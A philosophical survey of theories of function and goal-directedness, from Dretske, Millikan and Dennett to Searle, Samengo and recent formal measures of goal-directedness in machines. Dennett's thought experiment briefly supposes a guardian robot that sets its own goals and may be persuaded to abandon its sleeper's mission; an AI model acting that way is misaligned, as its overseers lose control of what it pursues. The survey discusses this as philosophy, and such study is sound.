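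A frog that snaps at a lead pellet raises the same problem. Its eye may wrongly signal a fly, or it may correctly signal a dark moving patch, with the mistake coming later in the brain. Dennett notes that adding "or a pellet" to what the signal means removes every error. History narrows the options, because catching flies, not pellets, helped frogs survive. But an organ that helped earlier fish detect both tilt and acceleration may have no single correct description. Godfrey-Smith (1992) argues in *Indication and adaptation* that Dretske's attempt to explain representation in terms of correlation and function fails, but in a way that points towards a better theory.

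### The coin machine in Panama

Dennett thinks Dretske was wrong to look for a deep difference between assigned and natural functions. His first example is the "two-bitser", his name for the coin tester in an American drinks machine. When someone puts in a quarter, the device goes into a physical state he labels Q, and the machine accepts the coin. Sometimes it accepts a worthless metal slug. Physics explains both events equally well. Accepting the slug is a mistake only because the people who build, own and use the device want it to detect quarters.

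Somebody then installs the device in Panama. American mints struck the country's quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters, and standard vending machines cannot distinguish the two coins. The device reacts as before, but accepting a quarter-balboa is now correct, and a US quarter counts as a slug.

Dennett asks whether the device's acceptance of its first balboa is a mistake carried over from its earlier use. He imagines adding a counter that stands at 1,435,792 after ten years of American service, in case a record of the past makes a difference. He and Millikan answer that it depends on why the device is in Panama. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise-holder chose it because it can detect balboas, accepting the first one is correct. If it arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, though it may acquire the new function as soon as somebody sees a use for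 it.

Philosophers such as Jerry Fodor and John Searle could accept all this about a vending machine. They hold that people's intentionality, the way their thoughts are about things, is original, and that machines have only derived intentionality, which they get from people. Dennett replies that evolution also reassigns parts. The panda's "thumb" is a wrist bone that natural selection turned to a new use, and there is no record of when its function changed. He concludes that if the evidence supports two accounts of what an organ is for equally well, no further fact decides between them.

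The same thing could happen to the dial. If an electrician turns it by a right angle and remounts it, a reading of 4 degrees now means that the bow is down, though nothing inside the instrument has changed. A goal in the feedback theorists' sense cannot change in this way, because it depends on the setting stored inside the machine.

### The robot that guards a sleeper

Dennett's second example is a person who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and arranges to sleep in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. The capsule will need power and protection for over 400 years, and the sleeper's descendants may not care enough to provide them. A fixed installation could not move if somebody decided to build a motorway through it. The sleeper therefore puts the capsule inside a giant robot that can look for energy and avoid danger.

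The sleeper cannot give orders, so the robot has to make its own plans. It may meet other robots with similar missions and have to decide whether to compete or cooperate with them. It sets itself subsidiary goals, some of which take a century to pursue and some of which may be mistakes. Another robot might even persuade it to give up its mission. The robot can also report its own internal states. Yet anyone who thinks artefacts have only derived purposes has to say that all the robot's goals are really the sleeper's.

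Dennett then applies the same reasoning to people. The biologist Richard Dawkins described organisms as "survival machines" that natural selection built to carry genes into the future. If the robot's purposes belong to the sleeper because it exists to protect the sleeper, then human purposes should belong to our genes, because our bodies exist to preserve them. Few people would accept this about themselves. Dennett holds that our intentionality is real but derived, and that a robot's or a map's is derived in the same way.

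### Whether natural selection lends its purposes

Dennett himself notes that the sleeper has foresight and designs the robot deliberately, while genes cannot reason and benefit from the design process without doing any designing. He therefore traces our purposes to natural selection itself. Selection favours some effects over others, as it favoured the heart's pumping over its sound, so there are reasons for how bodies work even though nothing represented those reasons at the time. Dennett finds it satisfying that the chain of derived purposes ends in a blind process.

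But "derived" now refers to two different relations. The dial has its purpose because the crew have a goal of their own and use the dial to reach it. Natural selection has no goal that it uses zebrafish to reach. Fish that could right themselves left more offspring, and their descendants inherited the reflex. This history explains why the fish has the reflex, and perhaps also why the reflex can malfunction, but it does not involve anyone using the fish as an instrument.

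Dennett could reply that he means only that the standard of success comes from outside the individual. In that sense, the purposes of fish and people may well be derived, but it does not follow that they belong to something else, just as a nose inherited from a grandmother does not belong to the grandmother.

The robot has a maker with purposes, but that may not settle whether it has purposes of its own. Suppose the capsule fails in 2200 and the sleeper dies, but the robot cannot detect this and defends the capsule for another two centuries. Like the ownerless torpedo, it is then working towards something that nobody else wants. Or suppose it has left the capsule to join another robot's project. Someone who predicted its route from the sleeper's wishes would look for it in the wrong place. Human goals can also start with someone else. Parents may teach a child to be honest because it makes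 their own lives easier, and honesty can still become the child's own goal.

A goal's origin seems to matter less than what the individual can do with the goal. A newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest, which removes its rivals for food. Dennett says the chick surely has no idea why it does this, whereas a cold-blooded human murderer knows exactly what he is doing and why. He thinks many cases fall in between, so the reason for an action can belong more or less fully to the one who acts. The pumps rank very low on this scale because they cannot question or revise their setting. The robot ranks much higher, since by Dennett's description it makes plans, learns from its errors and can even abandon its mission.

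The example therefore counters the argument that the robot has no goals of its own merely because something else produced it. Anyone who accepts that argument must say the same about people. The example does not address the objections of Jonas, who argued that machines have no purposes because they need nothing, or of defenders of the organisational account, who would ask whether the robot rebuilds its own parts.

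### The duplicate without a history

Millikan's definition has a consequence that many people find hard to accept. She asks the reader to imagine that molecules come together by chance to form the reader's exact double. The double has a beating heart and scratches itself when it itches, but on her account its heart has no function and its scratching has no purpose, because neither has the right history. Philosophers usually call such a duplicate Swampman, after a similar example by Donald Davidson. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* expresses the opposing intuition by adapting Shylock's speech from *The Merchant of Venice* to say that Swampman has eyes and hands and laughs if you tickle him.

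Millikan compares the double to fool's gold, which has misled many people who knew what "gold" meant. She adds that nothing nearly as complex as the double has ever arisen without the right kind of history. Present abilities are therefore a reliable sign of purpose, just as red litmus paper is a sign of acid, but having those abilities is not the same as having a purpose.

A perfect forgery of a quarter would be a better comparison than fool's gold, which a chemist can tell from gold by testing it. No present test could distinguish the double from the reader, and the forged quarter is a forgery only because it did not come from the mint. Some properties clearly depend on the past in this way, and function could be one of them.

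The claim that goal-directed behaviour depends on the past is harder to believe. A chance duplicate of a zebrafish, placed in the tilting chamber, would right itself as quickly as the original. It would lose control of its posture if the signals from its otoliths were blocked, so it would pass Powers's test for a controlled variable as well as any other fish. On the organisational account, it would also have the goal of maintaining itself, because its parts rebuild one another. The selection view is the only one of these views on which the duplicate would have no purposes at all.

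If the duplicate breeds with an ordinary fish, its offspring will have otoliths partly because their parents' otoliths worked. A damaged otolith would then count as malfunctioning in the offspring but not in the duplicate, even if the damage was the same. This is consistent, but the distinction would not affect how a vet treated the two fish.

One response is to allow more than one sense of "function". Millikan distinguishes having a function from functioning as something, as a rock can function as a paperweight. According to *Functions and Populations*, Neander later distinguished two notions of function in the life sciences, and she separates functions from side effects and malfunctions only in the sense she called proper. The duplicate's heart functions as a pump, but whether it is supposed to pump may depend on history. The fish can have the goal of staying upright either way.

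### Functions acquired by learning

A duplicate can start to acquire a relevant history at once if it can learn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* notes that defenders of such theories usually explain a thing's function by past selection, and that they count natural processes other than evolution as selection. Learning seems to be such a process, because an animal tries various responses and the ones that work tend to persist because they worked.

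Dretske used this to answer the robot case. In a letter to Dennett, he wrote that people could in principle build an artefact that acquired original intentionality, but not one that had it from the start. However well the engineers anticipated the robot's surroundings, the functions they gave it would be merely assigned. After days or years of learning, some of its internal states could acquire natural functions.

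Fodor objected that Dretske needs a sharp line between the period when a state is acquiring its meaning and the period when it can be wrong, and he questioned whether anything marks that line. The objection seems less serious than Dennett takes it to be, since a footpath also comes into existence gradually, without any particular walker creating it. Fodor also objected that the account gives no fixed meaning to innate states. Dretske replied that he did not believe in innate concepts or beliefs.

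Dennett's own objection is harder to answer. If trial and error within one lifetime can give a state a natural function, trial and error over many generations should be able to do the same for an innate state. Dretske's later account of the senses allows for this, since on that account the senses inherit their functions from evolution. But thoughts still get theirs only from learning, and Dennett sees no reason why learning could reveal to an organism what its states really mean if selection could not.

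An engineer could let the ship's controller learn in a simple way, with one fixed aim of keeping the heel small. After a few weeks of loading, it might start the pumps whenever the crane's motor draws a surge of current, because doing so has kept the ship more level. Nobody programmed it to respond to the surge, and perhaps nobody on board knows that the surge matters. By Dretske's standard, and probably by Millikan's, the surge signal would now have the function of indicating that a load is coming, even though no designer assigned it.

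The controller kept the new response because it served an aim the engineer had chosen, so the controller has gained a function but not a new final goal. Much the same is true of a rat that learns a maze to find food, since the rat did not choose to be hungry.

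## The view that purpose lies in the observer's description

When the ship's controller responds to a surge in the crane's motor by starting the pumps, one engineer may say that the controller is trying to get ahead of the load, while another may say only that a current closed a switch. On the observer view, the controller has a goal only relative to the first engineer's description. The same holds for the zebrafish, since a biologist can say that it is trying to stay upright or can list the nerves and muscles that turn it.

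Supporters of the view disagree about how much depends on the observer. Some think words like "goal" describe nothing in the system itself. Others think these words describe something real that observers would miss without them and can be wrong about.

### Purposes for, of and in a device

The cybernetician Gordon Pask distinguished the purpose *for* a thing, the purpose *in* it and the purpose *of* it. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* explains his idea with a cigarette lighter. Someone tired of buying matches decides to design a lighter. Lighting cigarettes is the purpose *for* the lighter, which exists before the lighter does, and the finished lighter has that purpose *in* it. If archaeologists dig up an unknown object and discover that it makes a flame when handled in a certain way, they may conclude that making flames was the purpose *of* the object, and this purpose belongs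 to their description.

The officer has a purpose for the tilt dial. If divers find the dial in a wreck centuries later and work out that it showed heel, they are describing the purpose of the dial. If they decided instead that it was a barometer, they would be wrong because of what the officer did with it, so even a purpose "of" a device has to match something outside the description. Nobody had a purpose for the otolith, but on this account a biologist can still speak of the purpose of an organ, so long as nobody infers a designer from it.

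Purposes "in" a device are harder to identify because "in" covers both a designer's purpose and a working control system, the two things that the feedback and instrument views disagree about. A compass has the purpose of indicating north in it because somebody designed it for that, however it works. According to *Cybernetics, Experience, and the Concept of Self*, by contrast, a thermostat has the purpose of keeping the temperature near its reference value, although an outside agent sets that value. The passive dial has a purpose in it in the compass's sense but not the thermostat's, because it doesn't keep anything near a reference value.

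### What the observer supplies

In *A Ship without a Rudder*, Glanville argues that we can judge whether a system is stable only by reference to a goal, as we judge a yacht's course by the buoy it is heading for. The buoy can serve as a reference only if it is stable too, so it needs a goal of its own. The series of goals either never ends or turns back on itself, because a goal is its own goal or because the yacht and the buoy serve as references for each other. He concludes that the observer decides both that a system is stable and what its goal is.

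The gauge supports part of this argument, since the International Maritime Organization had to choose how much metacentric height is enough for each kind of ship. But an anchored buoy can stay in place without having a goal, and a bare hull can right itself after a push whether or not anyone has chosen upright as its goal.

Glanville adds that an observer who calls a system stable but sees no goal must assume an invisible one inside it. Such a system may behave in any way, even seemingly at random, and still count as stable. Because the assumption fits any behaviour, it cannot help predict what the system will do. His argument shows that somebody has to choose the standard for "stable enough", but he wants a stronger conclusion.

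Maturana and Varela, in *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, also place purpose with the observer, but they start from how machines work. They define a machine's organisation as the relations between its components. An observer puts the machine to some use, connects its inputs with its outputs, and calls the result its purpose. Naming a purpose helps a listener imagine the machine quickly, so someone who hears that the pumps keep the ship level doesn't need a wiring diagram. But the purpose is not one of the components and plays no part in the machine's operation. For the same reason, Maturana and Varela call living things "purposeless systems".

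Maturana and Varela think that some facts about a living thing do not depend on the observer. An observer sets an ordinary machine's boundary by choosing what to count as its inputs and outputs, but a cell produces its own boundary and so is an individual whether or not anyone is watching. Varela later gave up the claim that purpose lies in the observer's description, and argued in a 2002 article with Andreas Weber that organisms have purposes of their own. *Living systems* compares Maturana's approach with the enactive approach, which Varela helped to found, on whether biologists should use the language of purpose at all.

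The claim that purposes play no part in how a machine operates is right about the dial, since nothing inside it changes with the officer's reasons for reading it. The claim is less convincing about the pumps. The setting in the control box is a component, and changing it from 0 to 10 changes where the ship comes to rest. Maturana and Varela could answer that an engineer who reports the setting has described the machine fully, and that calling the setting a goal adds nothing. Their disagreement with the feedback view would then be partly about the word "goal".

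### Values and the function of the heart

In *The Construction of Social Reality*, Searle (1995) distinguishes intrinsic features, such as an object's mass, which exist whatever anybody thinks, from observer-relative features, which exist only because of somebody's attitudes. For example, an object is a screwdriver only because people made it as one, use it as one or regard it as one. Searle holds that its being a screwdriver is still a matter of fact that anyone can find out, although it would not be one in a world without minds.

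Searle then applies the distinction to organs. It is a fact of nature that the heart pumps blood and that pumping helps the animal survive. Someone who calls pumping the heart's *function* adds, according to Searle, that survival is worth having. If people thought that the most important thing was to glorify God by making thumping noises, the heart's function would be to thump, and noisier hearts would be better. Similarly, he argues, a reflex of the inner ear keeps the image on the retina steady, but this is its function only for those who already value survival.

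Searle finds further evidence in how people talk about functions. Oars are for rowing, and rowing consists in pressing on water relative to a fixed fulcrum, yet nobody would say that oars are for pressing on water relative to a fixed fulcrum. He thinks claims about causes are not sensitive to wording in this way. Explanations, however, are also sensitive to wording. The ship's lean may also be the event that ruined the captain's lunch, but "the pumps started because of the event that ruined the captain's lunch" does not explain why they started. Nobody concludes from this that the reason the pumps started depends on an observer.

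Weber (2017), in *How objective are biological functions?*, answers the argument about values. He takes a claim about function to relate a part, its activity, the type of system it belongs to, and a goal state such as survival. The claim is neither true nor false until somebody specifies the goal state, after which it has a truth value like any other claim. Even people who valued only the heart's thumping noise could discover that hearts contribute to survival by pumping.

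This reply leaves open who or what sets the goal state. Searle would say that we do, and defenders of the organisational account would say that the animal's own body does, because it breaks down without the heart. Searle's objection to the selection view shows how much our sympathies can affect the choice. Colds spread germs, and there would be no colds if they did not, but nobody calls spreading germs the function of a cold. A defender of the selection view could reply that spreading germs is a function of whatever in the virus makes people sneeze, which sounds odd mainly because we take the patient's side.

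Searle makes an exception for minds, because he holds that beliefs and desires are intrinsic to whoever has them. If a zebrafish consciously wants to be upright, that goal is the fish's own, even though its otoliths have a function only relative to us. On his account, a bacterium without a mind has no goals, even if it is good at finding sugar.

### Patterns that prediction picks out

Dennett's version of the view leaves more for the observer to find in the world. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) compares three ways of predicting what a thing will do. Someone taking the physical stance works out the behaviour from the thing's materials and the laws of physics. Someone taking the design stance assumes that the thing will work as designed, which is how most people know when an alarm clock will ring. If the clock is full of liquid helium, one has to go back to the physics. Someone taking the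 intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly.

The intentional stance works on people and most animals, and to some extent on many other things. Dennett applies it to a thermostat that turns off the boiler once it "believes" the room is warm enough, and to apple trees, which he describes as cautious about concluding that spring has come. An electrician told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but can be tricked into taking the second-best, and the electrician used this idea to protect a water pump.

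Dennett does not conclude that beliefs and goals are fictions. He calls belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon" that people can detect only by using this strategy. To show what they would miss without it, he imagines a Martian who can predict the behavior of every particle in a human body but knows nothing of beliefs or desires. A woman answers the telephone and learns that her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner, and an observer from Earth predicts that a car with two people in it will arrive within the hour. The Martian can calculate the same arrival, but the observer's success seems miraculous to him, because the car could take many routes and the observer has calculated none of them. In a passage quoted in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, Dennett says that such patterns impose themselves "not quite inexorably but with great vigor" and persist despite small physical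 disturbances.

The design stance is enough for the ship's pumps. An officer who knows how they work gains nothing by adding that they want the ship to be level. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* turns this into a test, by which it makes sense to say that an animal is seeking food when this unites many different movements, set off by different sensory inputs, that no single physiological explanation covers. A thermostat fails the test because one mechanism accounts for every time it closes the switch, and so do the pumps. The crew pass because they may keep the ship level by pumping water, moving cargo or stopping the crane. Although people decide whether such unity interests them, whether one mechanism explains all the cases does not depend on their decision.

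### How readily people see purposes

People also describe things in terms of goals when doing so predicts very little. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel published *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*. They showed 34 students a short silent film of two triangles and a circle moving in and around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. They asked the students only to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living beings, mostly people.

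Adults tend to classify artefacts by what the maker intended. In experiments that Adee Matan and Susan Carey published in 2001, people heard about objects that one person had made for one purpose, such as making tea, and another person was using for something else, such as watering flowers. Adults and six-year-olds judged that the object made for tea was still a teapot, but four-year-olds did not reliably do so.

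In a 1999 study by the psychologist Deborah Kelemen, children in the first, second and fourth grades were more likely than adults to choose explanations that gave natural things a purpose, for example that rocks are pointy so that animals can scratch themselves when they itch. When Kelemen first told the children how physical processes form such things, only the fourth-graders' answers shifted at all. In 2013 Kelemen, Joshua Rottman and Rebecca Seston had 80 physical scientists at leading American universities judge statements such as "Trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe". Scientists who had to answer within about three seconds accepted more of these statements than those who could take their time, although the scientists as a whole accepted fewer than students and other adults did.

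How natural a description feels is therefore poor evidence that a thing has a goal. But the experiments do not support the strongest version of the observer view, that purposes lie entirely in people's descriptions. If that were true, the scientists in a hurry would not have made a mistake, yet Kelemen and her colleagues counted the statement about trees as an error.

### Where the observer draws the boundary

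In *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, Samengo (2017) argues from physics that observers bring goals into existence. A system that pursues a goal reaches the same final state, or one of a few similar ones, from many starting points, so someone who sees only the final state cannot tell where the system started. Entropy, roughly, measures how many arrangements a system might be in, so it falls as the system approaches its goal. Samengo also holds the converse, that an observer can ascribe a goal to any system whose entropy falls.

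The laws of physics are reversible, however, so information about the starting point cannot disappear and has to go somewhere outside the system. Her example is a gas in two chambers with a small door between them. A demon, which the physicist James Clerk Maxwell invented for a thought experiment, watches the molecules and opens the door only for those coming from the right. Eventually all the gas is on the left, wherever the molecules started, as if it wanted to shrink.

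In a simplified example with ten molecules, each molecule starts on the left or the right, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible starting arrangements, and all of them lead to the same final one. The gas has lost ten bits of information about its past. But the demon had to record where each molecule came from, so its memory, which began blank, can now be in any of 1,024 states. An observer who considers only the gas sees 1,024 possible starting states lead to one final state, while an observer who includes the demon sees them lead to 1,024 different final states, and so finds no fall in entropy and no goal. The demon can't continue forever, because its memory fills up and erasing it takes energy. Samengo concludes that a system needs a supply of order and a way to get rid of disorder to keep reaching its goal, and she calls this metabolism in a broad sense.

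The ship with pumps works in a similar way. After the crane has stopped, the pumps bring the ship upright from whatever angle it has reached. An engineer cannot tell from the dial alone what that angle was, but can tell from the levels in the ballast tanks, because the pumps had to move more water to correct a larger lean.

Ascribing a goal wherever entropy falls seems too generous, though. A hot cup of tea cools to room temperature from any starting temperature, and its entropy falls as it cools, but nobody thinks the tea is trying to cool down. Samengo accepts that any local fall in entropy, however trivial, allows an observer to ascribe a goal. She thinks observers do so only when they cannot see where the order comes from, or when keeping track of its source would take too much effort. The cool room is an obvious explanation for what happens to the tea. Saying that the gas wants something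 is an easy way to predict what it will do, although the predictions become less accurate if the demon sometimes stops working.

She concludes that agents with purposes are mental constructs and do not exist in themselves. This goes further than the example supports. The observer chooses the boundary but not what happens inside it. If the demon opened the door at random, the gas would stay spread out, and an observer who drew the same boundary around it would find no shrinking. Similarly, a country's population depends on where people draw its borders, but a census of the people within those borders can still be wrong.

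### A goal for any system

A team mostly from Google DeepMind makes a broader claim about boundaries. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. They argue that nobody can say whether a system has it without first choosing a frame, which consists of four decisions. For the ship's control box, these would be:

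- what belongs to the box and what belongs to its surroundings
- which variables to use when deciding whether the box is the source of its own actions
- what counts as really pursuing a goal
- which changes in its behaviour count as adapting

On this view, whether the box adapts depends on the standard the observer uses. The box responds differently when the ship leans 3 degrees than when it leans 5, so by one standard it adapts. But it responds the same way every time the ship leans 5 degrees, so by another standard it follows a fixed rule and never adapts.

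Where an observer draws the machine's boundary affects whose goal the pumps have. If the observer counts the officer's setting as part of the machine, the machine's goal changed from 0 degrees to 10 when the officer changed the setting. If the observer counts the setting as an input, like the signal from the sensor, the machine has had the same goal all along, which is to bring the ship to whatever angle somebody enters. Both descriptions are true and predict the same behaviour, but the first makes the pumps look like a system with a goal of its own, as the feedback view has it, while the second makes them look like a means to someone else's goal. The feedback and instrument views may disagree partly because their supporters draw this boundary in different places.

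The decision about goals matters most, because Abel and colleagues argue that anyone can describe any system with outputs as if it pursued a goal. A broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees could be described as having the goal of setting the temperature to 20, and a rock as having the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. They cite a result from reinforcement learning, in which programmers assign each outcome a number, called a reward, and a program learns to collect as much reward as it can. Researchers sometimes try to infer the rewards from behaviour. But if every outcome earns zero, all actions do equally well, whether pumps level the ship or capsize it, so a reward of zero fits any possible behaviour.

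A description that fits all possible behaviour gives no reason to expect any of it. Lighting a fire in the room also easily exposes the broken thermostat, because its output stays the same. Abel and colleagues mention interventions as a way to narrow down the possible rewards, along with principles such as a preference for simple explanations, but they say any such principle is one more commitment by the observer. They leave open how to choose a frame, though they suggest predictive power as one candidate. The observer's commitment is hardly arbitrary for someone who wants to know what the ship will do, and scientists make the same one when they measure temperature.

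In *Real Patterns*, Dennett uses an example to distinguish a good description from a merely possible one. He defines his "lost sock center" as the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he has ever lost. This point is as well defined as a centre of gravity, but he regards centres of gravity as real because they are good abstract objects to have in a theory. Nobody needs the lost sock center, whereas naval architects need a ship's centre of gravity to calculate its metacentric height.

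The ship with the saboteur's second control box shows how far the system itself limits the observer's choice of description. An observer can say that the ship has one goal, 10 degrees, or two goals that it never reaches, 0 and 20 degrees. Both descriptions give the same prediction after a wave, so a passenger who only wants to know how steep the deck will be can use either. But an engineer who is deciding whether to unplug the saboteur's box needs the second description to predict that the ship will then go to 0.

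### Using a gauge and describing it

By "observers and users" Searle means makers, designers, owners, buyers, sellers and anyone else who regards a thing as a screwdriver. This grouping blurs the difference between using a device and describing it. If a journalist writes that the dial measures the temperature of the sea, nothing changes on board, and the article would still be wrong if every newspaper repeated it for years. But if the officer started using the dial for something else, its function could change even if nobody described the new use.

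The dial's purpose therefore depends on its users but not on its observers. *Artefacts and Collective Intentionality* calls the claim that being a screwdriver is an observer-relative feature "either false or trivial", and emphasises what designers and users do, such as shaping the tool and turning a screw with it. The claim looks false if "observer" means an onlooker, and trivial if the word includes everyone who makes or uses the tool.

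Searle could accept much of this. He notes that most drivers probably do not know what a drive shaft is for, although somebody had to understand it for the shaft to have its function. His main point about tools, that their functions depend on minds, holds whether those minds belong to users or onlookers. The heart is a harder case because nobody chooses a heart for an end, as an officer chooses a dial. Its function can be observer-relative only in the sense that people who value survival describe it in a certain way. The screwdriver example does not support that kind of observer-relativity, since a screwdriver is a screwdriver mostly because of what people do with it.

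One could object that users have to observe too. Glanville points out that a helmsman has to watch a buoy to steer towards it, and concludes that observing and steering each involve the other. But the helmsman's choice of buoy determines where the yacht goes. A spectator on the beach who picks a different buoy as the yacht's goal will see the yacht sail past it.

### Observers with purposes of their own

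People usually describe things for a reason. Samengo says that observing goal-directed behaviour is itself goal-directed. Even Maturana and Varela state the purpose of their own work, and they concede that some organisms, themselves included, may at least appear to set purposes in advance. If a purpose exists only relative to an observer's description, the observer's purpose requires a second observer, whose purpose requires a third.

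Searle ends the regress at minds. Being a screwdriver is observer-relative, but thinking of something as a screwdriver is an intrinsic feature of the person who thinks it. He must therefore accept that some purposes exist without anyone describing them, and he needs a reason why only systems with minds can have them. Defenders of the organisational account would ask why a bacterium that must find sugar or fall apart does not qualify, and he cannot answer them with the distinction between intrinsic and observer-relative features alone.

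Others accept a circular account. Samengo conjectures that the brain creates a self in much the same way as it ascribes goals to dogs and self-driving cars, but with access to far more information. The observer and the thing observed are then in the same head, though she does not claim to know whether they are the same thing. A circular account avoids an endless series of observers, but it does not explain how the first observer came to have a purpose. Samengo also says that brains evolved to ascribe goals because doing so helps them predict the world and survive. If so, ascribing goals was useful to animals before anyone could describe it as useful.

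Dennett's view does not face the regress in the same way. He counts something as a believer if its behaviour can be predicted reliably and in detail from the intentional stance. A thing can be predictable without anybody predicting it, so an observer can have purposes without a second observer describing them. But the goals of people and animals then depend on how they behave, whether or not an observer notices.

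## Attempts to measure goal-directedness

Dennett held that a thing has a goal because its behaviour is predictable in terms of one. If so, it should be possible to measure how much the goal helps to predict the behaviour. Computer scientists have proposed several such measures since 2018, partly to find out whether AI systems pursue goals that nobody gave them, but the measures also apply to other machines, such as ballast pumps.

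To decide whether a goal is a system's own, a measurement would have to give different results for two systems that behave alike when only one of them owns the goal, and the same result no matter who carried it out. A measure that uses only behaviour cannot tell two such systems apart, so some researchers also look inside the system.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's comparison of stances into a calculation. An observer records a system's inputs and actions, then compares two kinds of description. A "device" description lists the system's response to each input, while in an "agent" description the system has a goal and mostly takes the best action for reaching it. The observer starts with even odds on the two kinds, calculates how probable the recorded behaviour is under each, and updates the odds by Bayes' rule.

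One test compared two descriptions of a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device description assumed that the triangle responded only to the cell in front of it and its own last move, which still allows about 10¹⁴ different sets of rules. The agent description assumed that it had the goal of reaching any one of the balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description made its path over 900 times as probable as the device description did. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description made its path more probable, by a factor of hundreds of millions.

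On another path, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon but turned away before reaching it and went to the green one. The device description fitted this path far better if the observer assumed that agents never change their goals, but the agent description did if the observer allowed for an occasional change. Orseau and colleagues accept that their result depends on such assumptions and call it a subjective probability. A longer record would reduce the influence of the starting odds, but the observer would still have to decide which descriptions to compare.

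They treat a thermostat as a borderline case, because "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the temperature close to the setting". The ship's pumps are presumably borderline too. The network that picks moves for the Go program AlphaGo is much easier to describe as an agent, even when it only reacts to the current position, because "it wants to win" is much shorter than a list of its internal numbers. A machine could therefore stop being an agent because an engineer found a simpler account of how it works, which seems a poor reason for it to lose a goal.

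### A score for the pumps

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better someone can predict a system's choices by assuming a goal than by guessing at random. They call their score maximum entropy goal-directedness. To calculate it, a researcher

1. writes the goal as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number,
2. finds, for each level of success, the most random way of choosing that achieves it, so as to assume nothing else about the system,
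3. picks the level that best predicts what the system actually does, and
4. compares that prediction with a random guess.

For a single choice d in situation s, with n possible actions, this comes to

score = max over β of the average of [ln p(d | s) − ln(1/n)]

where p(d | s) is proportional to exp(β × expected utility of d in s). The number β is larger the more strongly the choices favour the goal.

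Suppose that the pump controller has two actions, one that levels the ship and one that makes it lean further, and that it chooses the levelling action 9 times in 10. If levelling has a utility of 1 and leaning further has −1, the best value of β is about 1.1, which predicts the levelling action with a probability of 0.9. The score is then

0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

A controller that always levels the ship scores ln 2 (about 0.69), the maximum for two actions, while one that picks at random scores zero.

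The calculation uses only the situation, the action and the utility of the outcome, so the score is 0.37 whoever set the goal. It would be the same if the officer who chose upright had left the ship years ago. A zebrafish that bent the right way 9 times in 10 would also score 0.37. If a saboteur changed the setting to 20 degrees, the pumps' score for 20 degrees would rise and their score for upright would fall. The measure can therefore detect what the pumps now work towards, but not who chose it.

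A controller with crossed wires that makes the lean worse 9 times in 10 also scores 0.37 for the goal of staying upright. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that the score measures how unlikely the result is to be an accident. They add that anyone who objects can make the score negative when a system does worse than chance.

The passive dial scores higher than the pumps, even though it corrects nothing. Suppose that its needle can point to port or starboard, and that the "goal" is for the needle to agree with the tilt. A working dial always agrees, so it scores 0.69, nearly twice as much as the pumps. If the needle can point to any of 21 marks, all equally available, the dial scores ln 21, or about 3.04.

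MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that, with enough freedom in choosing the utility function, every deterministic system scores the maximum for the goal of doing what it does. They avoid this problem by measuring goals over things other than the system's own actions, such as the ship's heel. They also prove that a system always scores zero for an outcome it cannot affect, so a dial that nobody reads scores zero for keeping the ship upright.

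But if an officer reads the dial and moves ballast accordingly, the needle does affect the heel. A correct reading brings the ship level, and a wrong one makes it lean further. The dial then scores the full 0.69 for keeping the ship upright, although nothing inside it has changed. It gained the score by becoming useful to somebody, which on the instrument view gives it a function but not a goal.

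The score also doesn't distinguish means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can influence a distant outcome only through a nearer one, it scores at least as highly for the nearer outcome. If the pumps can protect the cargo only by changing the heel, their score for the heel is at least as high as their score for the cargo. The crew may want an upright ship only to keep the cargo dry, but no one could tell that from the pumps' score.

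The measure can still correct a mistake about what a system's goal is. In one experiment, a program had to cross a small grid to a goal area beside a cliff while wind sometimes pushed it off course. As the experimenters widened the goal area from one square to three, the program's score for the goal they had set fell from 37.8 to 16.8, but the best-fitting goal found by a search still scored above 32. The program always headed for the nearest squares, so a narrower goal predicted its moves better than the one the experimenters had set. Similarly, "bring the reading to zero" would predict the behavior of the pumps with the faulty sensor better than "bring the ship upright".

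### Absent cheese, stones and the fineness of goals

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They alter an example from MacDermott and colleagues, in which a mouse in a grid has cheese to its left or right. If there is no cheese, no route is better than any other, so a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one wandering about. If a stone replaces the mouse, it cannot move, so its best behaviour is again no different from random behaviour. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, the mouse's best behaviour is also no different from random behaviour.

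MacDermott and colleagues can answer that the score is zero in all three cases because no choice affects the outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard concede that this may deal with the stone. They object that no behaviour could score above zero in the grid without cheese, so a zero there does not show that the mouse has no interest in cheese. That is true, but MacDermott and colleagues themselves say that a lack of evidence for a goal need not mean that the goal is absent. An experimenter can test the mouse again in a grid with cheese. Likewise, the pumps score zero for levelling a ship that rests on blocks in dry dock, but the setting in the control box takes effect again once the dock floods.

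The objection about fineness is harder to answer. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry? Would it want cheese it could only eat tomorrow? The score can distinguish two such goals when they predict different moves, as it did in the grid with the cliff, and an experimenter can swap the cheese for something else. But some pairs of goals predict the same moves in every test anyone has run. Any record of the pumps so far would fit "keep the ship upright" and "keep the ship upright until 2050" equally well.

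The measure cannot avoid this problem, but every science shares it. The same measurements support "iron expands when heated" and "iron expands when heated until 2050", and few people conclude that thermal expansion depends on the observer. Rajcic and Søgaard make a more defensible claim when they say that a score describes the fit between a system and the model somebody used, and the case of the dial shows how much the choice of model matters.

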